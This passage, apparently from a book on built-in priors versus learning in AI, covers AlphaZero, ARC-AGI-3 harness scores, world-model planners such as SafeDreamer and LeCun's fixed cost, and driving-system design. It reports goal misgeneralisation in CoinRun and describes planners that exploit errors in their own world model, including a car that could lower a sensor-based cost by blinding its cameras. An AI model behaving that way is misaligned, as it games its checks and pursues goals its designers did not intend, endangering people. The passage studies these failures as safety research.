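| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero had trained on all 8 symmetric versions of every position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this step from AlphaZero because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack those symmetries. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that a program with enough computation can reach a very high level without using the symmetries, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the training procedure changed in other ways and AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips to generate its games.

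Chess also fits convolution badly, because pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. A prior that is only roughly right doesn't have to limit performance if the network can still represent the exceptions.

Marcus observed in 2018 that these programs couldn't learn the rules of a game for themselves, and he doubted that DeepMind could remove much more structure without losing performance. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which addressed the point about rules by replacing those inside the search with a learned world model. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

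MuZero kept built-in search, which helped its performance. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training method with one that used no search or world model, it learned the video game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. At Go, MuZero played better with more search time, up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second per move.

Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts search as a general method, so each can claim these programs as evidence for his view. They disagree more substantially about what other problems will need. Marcus has proposed ten candidates for built-in structure, including representations of objects, places and causes. In a 2017 debate with him, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be built in. Results from board games can't settle this question, because the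 games need few of the ten.

The programs are also general in a limited sense. DeepMind used the same learning procedure for every game but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### A test designed around human priors

Chollet's 2019 paper proposed a way to test for more general ability. Designers can get high scores on any one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the scores are little evidence of how well a system learns. He therefore created ARC, a set of small visual puzzles that assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted. People and machines would then start with roughly the same prior knowledge, and the test would measure what they learned from a few examples.

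The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. Astra's headline scores were 62.7% on the standard harness (the code that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

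On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. At the same maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the lower score came from the standard harness.

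The difference between the harnesses is good evidence that built-in structure still matters in a very large system. But keeping earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task and has nothing to do with objects or space. The results therefore support building in a general-purpose memory more than they support Marcus's list.

They also make it harder to argue that engineers must hand-code core knowledge for a machine to use it. On the harness with OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But the scores don't show where its priors came from. It could have learned the idea of an object from ordinary text and images, or from training tasks that people designed to teach it. The scores also don't show that it learns from as little total experience as a person, since the test counts only actions within the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra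 has general intelligence, and notes that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

### When the data fit more than one goal

All of these comparisons measure performance at a task with a clear goal. Safety also depends on which goal a system pursues, and more data may not settle that. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10.

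Researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 varied, computer-generated levels. The coin was at the far right of every level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm by pursuing the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since it was always for the coin. Another million levels of the same kind would have fitted both goals equally well, so which one the agent learned depended on its prior.

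Further tests showed how hard that prior is to predict. One part of the agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated how well things were going. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The part that chose actions had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to value being at the wall, even though the two parts shared most of their network and learned from the same games.

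In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so if the designer had meant "find lines", the agent would usually have made the wrong choice.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent go for it much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. It kept using the location as a clue until the cheese appeared across quite a large area during training.

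*CoinRun* (2023) proposes an agent that keeps learning in the changed levels without reward information from them, and reports that this agent learned to go for the coin. The method needs access to the new situations before it can correct the goal, which is a serious limitation if the first mistake could kill someone.

Building in a correct symmetry can rule out one wrong goal but leave another that fits the data equally well. Suppose designers built mirror symmetry into the CoinRun agent, so that it had to play a reversed level as the mirror image of the original. It could no longer learn simply to go right, but it could still learn to go to the end farthest from the start, and would then miss the coin as before.

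Randomising the coins' positions worked because the experimenters already knew that position was the misleading clue. Engineers who train a car on recordings of human drivers may not know which patterns they need to break, and white vans are only one possibility.

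## World models and built-in costs

The CoinRun agent learned its goal and its skills from the same rewards, with no separate specification of the goal. An agent that plans with a world model can separate them. The model predicts the outcome of each course of action, and a separate scoring rule ranks those outcomes. If designers could write that rule themselves and stop training from changing it, the agent would no longer have to learn its goal from data. This approach depends on how accurate the world model is, and on whether a rule written before training can refer to things the model learns later.

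### Planning step by step

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plans with a learned world model and scores safety separately from success.

1. It encodes the current observation, such as a camera image, as a latent state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. It draws many candidate sequences of actions and rolls each one out. The world model predicts the latent state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on.
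3. It scores each sequence. Learned networks estimate the reward and the cost (a penalty for unsafe events) at every predicted state, and critics estimate what will follow after the sequence ends.
4. It sets aside sequences whose predicted cost is over a limit, keeps the most rewarding of the rest, and draws new sequences that resemble them. If too few are within the limit, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
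5. After several rounds it carries out only the first action, looks at the result, and plans again.

Replanning limits how far a mistaken prediction can lead the agent astray, because each new observation replaces the predicted state with a real one.

Suppose a car at the crossing considers three plans.

| Plan | Predicted progress | Predicted chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 2% |
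| Slow down | 8 | 0.05% |
| Stop | 3 | 0.01% |

If the limit is 0.1%, the car slows down. A designer could instead subtract a penalty, multiplied by the probability of a collision, from the progress score. With a penalty of 100, carrying on scores 10 − 2 = 8 and slowing down scores 7.95, so the car carries on. With a penalty of 200, the scores are 6 and 7.9, so it slows down. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the agent's costs are over the limit and lowering it while they are under. One version of SafeDreamer combines such a penalty with the limit.

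Planning at every step is slow, so another version of SafeDreamer plans in the background. Its world model generates imagined experience, 15 steps at a time, and a second network learns from this experience to act without planning at each step.

### Written, learned and implicit models

Engineers can write a world model by hand. AlphaZero's search used hand-written rules of Go, and a car can use the physics of braking. At 15 m/s, with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the car needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m to stop. But no equation predicts what a child behind a van will do, so much of a driving model has to be learned from data.

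Designers can still require a system to have a world model. In Dreamer, the system on which SafeDreamer builds, one part must predict the next latent state, and it learns to do so in training. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then learned how actions change the scene from less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects. The planner received a picture of the desired result and searched for actions that would produce it. V-JEPA 2 doesn't predict every pixel. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), systems of this type learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that a model is useful if it predicts what the decision depends on.

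A network trained end to end might also develop a world model without being designed to. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings from models of dynamics to video generators.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simple kind of environment, an agent that is good enough at a wide variety of multi-step goals must contain a world model, whether or not anyone built one in. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

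The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a car that brakes on a wet patch of road either stops in time or slides, and an observer wants to infer the odds from the car's behaviour. The observer gives the car a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then stop in time on at most k of the next 100 attempts, or press the right button and then stop in time on more than k. The car can't influence the count, so a competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. It presses the right button when k is 0 and the left when k is 100. If it switches when k is about 90, the probability of stopping in time must be about 0.9. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole model without looking inside the agent.

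The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequences the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The table gives the largest possible error for δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Error if n = 101 | Error if n = 10,001 |
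|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

The last row matters most for safety. With n = 101, the permitted error for a one-in-a-thousand event is nearly five times the event's probability, so a very capable agent could behave as though the event never happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons need not learn rare transitions, which in driving would include a child running out from behind a van.

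The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent sees the complete state, and that every state can eventually lead to every other. The last assumption excludes fatal accidents, which are irreversible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose actions partly at random, and requires the agent to handle fewer goals. It still assumes that every state can eventually lead to every other.

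The theorem depends mainly on its requirement of varied, multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal while its behaviour reveals nothing about P. The agent does not have to do well at every goal, though. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, and the researchers still recovered an accurate model on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that needs good performance only on average over a set of test goals. An agent that is optimal for a single reward has learned less, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) treats it as having only a partial world model. A car trained to copy human drivers may be closer to this case than to a general agent.

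Extraction can also mislead if the agent is less competent than the observer thinks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent fails at its goals, one can construct a false world model in which its behaviour looks nearly optimal.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be built without learning a model, and count this as a reason to build one in explicitly. But the theorem could equally support the opposite policy, because designers have less need to build in a model if a general learner acquires one anyway. The theorem shows that the information in the model is present in the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent plans with it. It also does not compare the safety of the two designs.

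### Accurate routes from a false map

A network can do very well at a task and still have an incoherent model of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The training data contained lists such as "east, north, north" but no map. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

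How often a model makes legal moves is a weak test of whether it understands a game. Vafa and colleagues describe a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test. When two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both routes. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and another trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map reconstructed from the second network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors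 at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so a few slips in an otherwise correct map would not explain these faults.

To test whether the false maps affected the network's routes, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to the destination. The table shows how often the complete route was still valid.

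| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk network was larger and had about 40 times as much training data, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage. A network of the same size, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes, also failed almost completely when 10% of its turns were replaced with detours. The random walks covered places and turns that efficient routes avoid. Placing coins randomly in CoinRun added variety in a similar way, which broke the link between coins and the right-hand wall.

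These results are consistent with the theorem. The networks trained on efficient routes were competent at one kind of journey, but the detours showed that their competence didn't extend to slightly different journeys.

### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit those predictions.

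Under Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law. They concluded that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits but didn't carry over to forces.

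Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the original transformer's failure to missing priors. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words, and it never fully learned which were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, but small errors then accumulated as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from its errors.

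The improved network predicted orbits well but still didn't represent forces properly. With the last 100 positions available, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and continued the curve, as the astronomer Kepler might have done. So they let it see only the last two positions. In Newtonian physics these are enough, because the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)²

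With this restriction, a linear readout recovered the force from the network's activity almost exactly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.9 when the network was given 100 positions.

So a prior about time, with no built-in law of gravity, determined which model the network learned. This supports building in some structure, though much more general structure than a hand-written physics engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with situations unlike its training. In their tests, it predicted orbits less accurately than the network that continued the curve, so a team choosing by prediction error would have rejected it.

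### How planning exploits mistakes

A planner uses its world model to choose actions, so errors in the model can affect what it does. Suppose the model is wrong about the next state with probability e at each step, and each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1. Planners usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor g, less than 1, for every step of delay, so the total discounted reward is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

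Let e be the chance that the model mispredicts a given step, and g the discount factor, with reward of at most 1 per step. One wrong prediction can make all later ones wrong, so the plan's reward can be misjudged by up to 1/(1 − g). The discounted number of steps at which this can happen is also 1/(1 − g), so the error in a plan's estimated value can reach e/(1 − g)², ignoring constants. If e = 0.001 and g = 0.99, this is 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10 units out of a possible 100. For a more far-sighted agent with g = 0.999, the bound is 1,000 units out of a possible 1,000, which no longer guarantees anything. These are worst cases, and replanning often does much better.

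A planner also tends to find the worst cases, because it picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a car considers 100 fast plans that would each cause a collision, along with many slower, safe ones. The model detects 99% of dangerous plans, and its errors are independent. The chance that it detects all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one dangerous plan passes as safe, and the car chooses it because it is faster. With only 10 dangerous plans, this would happen about 10% of the time, so in this example searching harder makes the car less safe even though the model is the same.

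A network that only copies human drivers doesn't search for plans that a world model misjudges. But an agent that practises inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors, even if it never plans while driving. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents a method that trains robots entirely inside a video world model so that they don't damage anything while learning. The method estimates reward and cost separately. If the video model wrongly shows a cup surviving a fall, the robot will learn that dropping cups is safe.

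Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, try to contain the problem in two ways. Their system, SPOWL, uses several networks to estimate the cost of each step in a plan and takes the highest estimate. It also trains a cautious policy (a rule that goes straight from state to action) and follows the plan only if the plan's first action looks at least as rewarding as the policy's and no more costly. Otherwise it takes the cautious action. This should catch many bad plans, but the comparison also relies on learned estimates, so it won't help if those estimates and the planner are both wrong about the same unfamiliar scene.

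### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulations in which robots perform tasks such as reaching a goal and receive a cost for safety violations. Researchers use it to compare model-based agents, which have a world model, with model-free agents, which learn what to do without an explicit one. Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer achieved nearly zero cost on various tasks, with both camera images and simpler inputs, and outperformed competing agents of both types. Latyshev and colleagues also report near-zero violations for SPOWL.

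*PIGDreamer* (2025) gives average scores for a later system of the Dreamer type and four model-free methods.

| Agent | World model | Average reward | Average cost | Cost limit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | No | 11.3 | 28.3 | 25 |
| FOCOPS | No | 8.9 | 38.8 | 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 5.2 | 26.6 | 25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | No | 9.9 | 24.9 | 25 |
| PIGDreamer | Yes | 14.5 | 6.0 | 2 |

On average, PIGDreamer earned more reward than its rivals, at less than a quarter of any rival's cost. But the cost comparison is unfair because the designers set the model-free agents' cost limit at 25. Three of the four came within about 13% of that limit, whereas PIGDreamer's cost was three times its own limit. PIGDreamer also used privileged information, meaning facts about the simulation that its ordinary observations leave out. Results varied by task, and on one in which a simulated car drives to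 a goal, CPO earned 23.2 at a cost of 28.2, while PIGDreamer earned 14.5 at a cost of 4.2.

PIGDreamer still earned the highest average reward under the tightest limit, which is impressive because a stricter limit would normally reduce reward. The results suggest that world models help agents learn to avoid costs in these simulations, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the world model itself, because the agents differed in many other ways.

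Learning about danger also involves risk because, as Latyshev and colleagues point out, an agent needs to encounter unsafe states to model them accurately and could avoid them all only with complete knowledge in advance. The agent can crash thousands of times in a simulator, but on a road it faces the same problem as Bolles's rat, which can't learn about predators by being eaten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes a world model as a way to detect danger earlier, not as a replacement for a separate safety layer.

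### LeCun's hard-wired cost

In the simulations, a program defines the cost and gives it to the agent. A machine in the physical world needs another source, and Yann LeCun proposed one in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His design has separate modules, including a perception module, a world model, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module with two parts. The first part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate discomfort, which for a robot might come from excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. The second part, a critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost that a situation will lead to later. The agent plans actions to keep the sum of the two low.

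Training can improve the world model and the critic, but it can't change the intrinsic cost. LeCun has therefore built in the goal while leaving nearly all knowledge of the world to learning. This seems at odds with his telling Marcus that none of Marcus's ten candidates had to be innate. A very simple animal might also work this way. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that animals need, at a minimum, to model and regulate their own internal state, even when they have no detailed model of their surroundings.

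Discomfort of this kind protects the robot but does little to protect anyone else. LeCun suggests that designers could add costs that make machines behave well towards people. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, objected in a 2023 critique that nobody knows how to write such a cost. A robot can detect a low battery from its voltage, but no sensor detects harm to a person.

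### Byrnes on innate drives

Much the same difficulty arose in evolution, because genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity in a person's cortex will come to represent a friend or a fast-moving ball. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes explains this by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a world model during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions and does its own crude sensory processing.

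Learned predictors connect innate circuits to the world model. When something hits a person in the face, innate circuits trigger a flinch. A predictor uses that flinch as a training signal and learns which patterns in the world model regularly come just before it. After a few blows from a ball, the sight of one approaching is enough to trigger the flinch. The flinch and the predictor's wiring are genetic, but the person has to learn the association with the ball from experience. Byrnes thinks similar predictors let innate drives respond to thoughts and plans, so imagining a meal can be attractive before there is any food.

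Byrnes's theory is about the brain, and parts of it remain speculative. He places the entorhinal cortex in the subsystem that learns from scratch, but if grid cells really form a torus in ten-day-old rats, this region has useful structure before the animal explores. He could reply that his definition of learning from scratch allows for innate architecture and learning rules, and that neural activity could have shaped the circuit before then.

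### Can a fixed cost refer to learned concepts?

On both accounts, a fixed cost can refer to a learned concept only through something else that is learned. A designer can't write "penalise unit 417 when it is active", because unit 417 doesn't stand for anything before training. The designer can instead fix a signal, such as a collision sensor, and a procedure for learning what predicts it.

The learned link is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, where the critic learned to assign a high value to the wall. A car's critic that learned from collisions near white vans might likewise assign a low cost to passing a brown one. The intrinsic cost would be correct throughout, but it would register the mistake only on impact.

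Designers could use labelled examples instead of collisions. They could train a detector to recognise pedestrians in the world model's latent states, then freeze it and attach a fixed penalty. But if the world model keeps learning, the meaning of its latent states may change, and the frozen detector would then misinterpret them. Freezing the world model too would avoid this, but the car could no longer learn about new kinds of road user. Retraining the detector whenever the world model changes would keep it up to date, but the cost would again be partly learned.

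If the cost depends on a sensor reading, a planner can lower it either by avoiding the harm or by keeping the sensor from detecting it. For example, a car penalized for each pedestrian it detects nearby could lower its predicted cost by taking streets where low sun dazzles its cameras. A planner with a better world model is more likely to find such a route.

Built-in costs are most dependable when a simple measurement closely matches what designers care about. For example, a self-driving car can measure its distance to the nearest obstacle without a learned concept of a van or a child. But to anticipate a child who is still out of sight, it can rely only on its learned predictions.

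## Modular planners against single networks in driving tests

A planner can only avoid dangers that show up in its input. In a modular car, the planner receives input that other modules have already processed, whereas an end-to-end learner works directly from camera images. For years engineers compared these designs mainly by theoretical argument, but they can now also test them in realistic simulated traffic.

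### A child steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s when a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. The car needs 6.7 m to stop if it brakes at 7.5 m/s², so it must start braking within a third of a second. A modular pipeline handles the scene in four stages, and each stage passes on less information than it receives.

1. Perception lists the objects in the images. The child's feet were visible under the van a second earlier, but they never reached the list because the detector looks for whole people.
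2. Prediction forecasts where each object will go. The simplest method assumes that everything keeps its current velocity, so a child standing at the kerb stays there. A turned head might suggest otherwise, but the object list doesn't include it.
3. Planning selects a trajectory. If it receives only the likeliest path for each person, it can't allow for a less likely path that crosses the road.
4. Control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands. The trajectory doesn't include the reason for stopping, so a controller tuned for comfort may brake too gently.

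If perception takes 0.3 seconds to confirm that the child is real, the car has used 3 m of its spare 3.3 m, and no later module can recover that distance. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the interfaces between modules brittle. For example, designers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, or build a prediction module whose forecasts the planner can't use.

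Failures also accumulate along the chain of modules. If each of five modules works correctly 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work correctly 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time. At least one module therefore fails about one time in 200, compared with one in 1,000 for any single module. Real systems can do better if a later module compensates for an earlier one's mistake, for example by leaving a wide margin around parked vans.

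With a single network, engineers don't have to decide in advance which information to discard. Training could teach the network to slow down when feet appear under a van, but only if the training data contain enough such scenes. The network could also learn the easier pattern of keeping the car's current speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s is usually still travelling at about that speed a moment later, so the network would match human drivers most of the time but fail when the child appears. Guan and colleagues warn that jointly trained networks can rely too much on the car's own motion and too little on the cameras. Engineers also find it harder to trace the cause of a failure, because there may be no object list to show whether the network failed to detect the child or detected the child but kept going.

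### Why small errors grow when a network imitates

Most end-to-end driving networks learn by imitating recorded human drivers. Their errors can also accumulate, though over time rather than from one module to the next. If the network lets the car drift 20 cm towards the kerb, the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, because careful drivers are rarely in that position. The network's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the car further from the situations in the recordings.

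Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a limit on this growth that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a network chooses the wrong action with probability e in the situations the human driver met, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, imitation can add as much as eT² to the total cost, because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a chance of about e each time, and can raise the cost of up to T steps after it.

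For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every mistake stayed isolated. In some problems, the expected number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each prediction becomes the input for the next, and their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same e and T.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

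1. Train a network on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the network act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give a limit of 0.1. This second limit uses a slightly different e, the error rate in situations the network itself reaches, which may be harder to keep low.

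The size of u matters a lot for safety. A driver can correct a 20 cm drift within a second or two, so u is small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the journey, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to eT². Corrective data therefore help most with mistakes that someone can still correct, and help less with irreversible ones such as hitting a child. Collecting the data also means letting a half-trained network drive. This was harmless in the video games where Ross and colleagues tested their method, but could be dangerous on a road.

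A hand-written rule that steers towards the middle of the lane doesn't drift in this way. It works the same at 20 cm from the middle as at 2 cm, much as the update rule for grid cells works at every position.

### How much data each design needs

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They start by noting that confirming a very low failure rate takes a huge number of test cases, and they expect training to need far more.

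Splitting the system into parts can reduce this number because some accidents happen only when several things go wrong together. For example, the car hits a vehicle ahead when that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. The probability of both is P(danger) × P(miss, given danger). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. Engineers can then measure the miss rate on all vehicles in their recordings instead of waiting for rare dangerous ones.

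Suppose an accident requires T parts to fail at once, and the failure of earlier parts makes the next failure at most c times as likely. The probability of an accident is then at most cᵀ times the product of the separate failure rates. With three parts that each fail once in a million cases, and c = 1.1, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Checking this figure directly would take about 10¹⁸ tests, which is too many to run. By their formula, about 16 million test cases without a failure of any part would support it with 95% confidence.

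This is consistent with the arithmetic for five modules in a chain, where one failure is enough to spoil the result. Here the parts back each other up, so all of them have to fail to spoil it. The benefit comes from having independent backups, which two separately trained end-to-end networks could in principle also provide.

The argument depends on its assumption about c, and the child behind the van is a difficult case for it. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000.

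| When the camera misses someone, the radar also misses them | c | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 time in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every time | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A van that hides the child from both sensors moves c towards the bottom row. The van also reverses the assumption about danger, because a child about to step into the road is both in danger and unusually hard to see. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the car almost never fails when all its parts work, apart from events such as a burst tyre. This assumption leaves out accidents in which every module works but an interface fails to pass on the crucial fact.

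Later theory suggests a smaller gap, though it concerns models that generate a chain of steps rather than driving. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), if the training data include the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the length of the chain. If the data include only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to the length, but no faster. End-to-end learning can even be easier, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the individual step is hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so a learner needs no examples to learn that answer. Similarly, a car doesn't need to recognise every make of van to slow down beside one.

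### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

Tests of driving systems are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the score depends on how close that path is to the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions determine the situations it faces next, so small errors can grow.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Their benchmark, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car being tested.

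| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic | Match to human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, was over twenty years old and still drove better than all the learned planners. It follows the middle of the lane and sets its acceleration to

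a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The designer chooses a, v₀, s\* and δ. With a = 1 m/s² and δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the safety margin accelerates at about 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to half the margin, it brakes at about 3 m/s².

Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed by adding a simple planner to this rule. The planner generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and assumes that all other road users keep a constant velocity. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, picks the best-scoring one, and brakes hard if even that one leads to a collision within two seconds.

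The learned PDM-Open matched the human paths best, but in one closed-loop scenario it extrapolated its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. In the same scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which reduced its match to the human path but did not affect safety.

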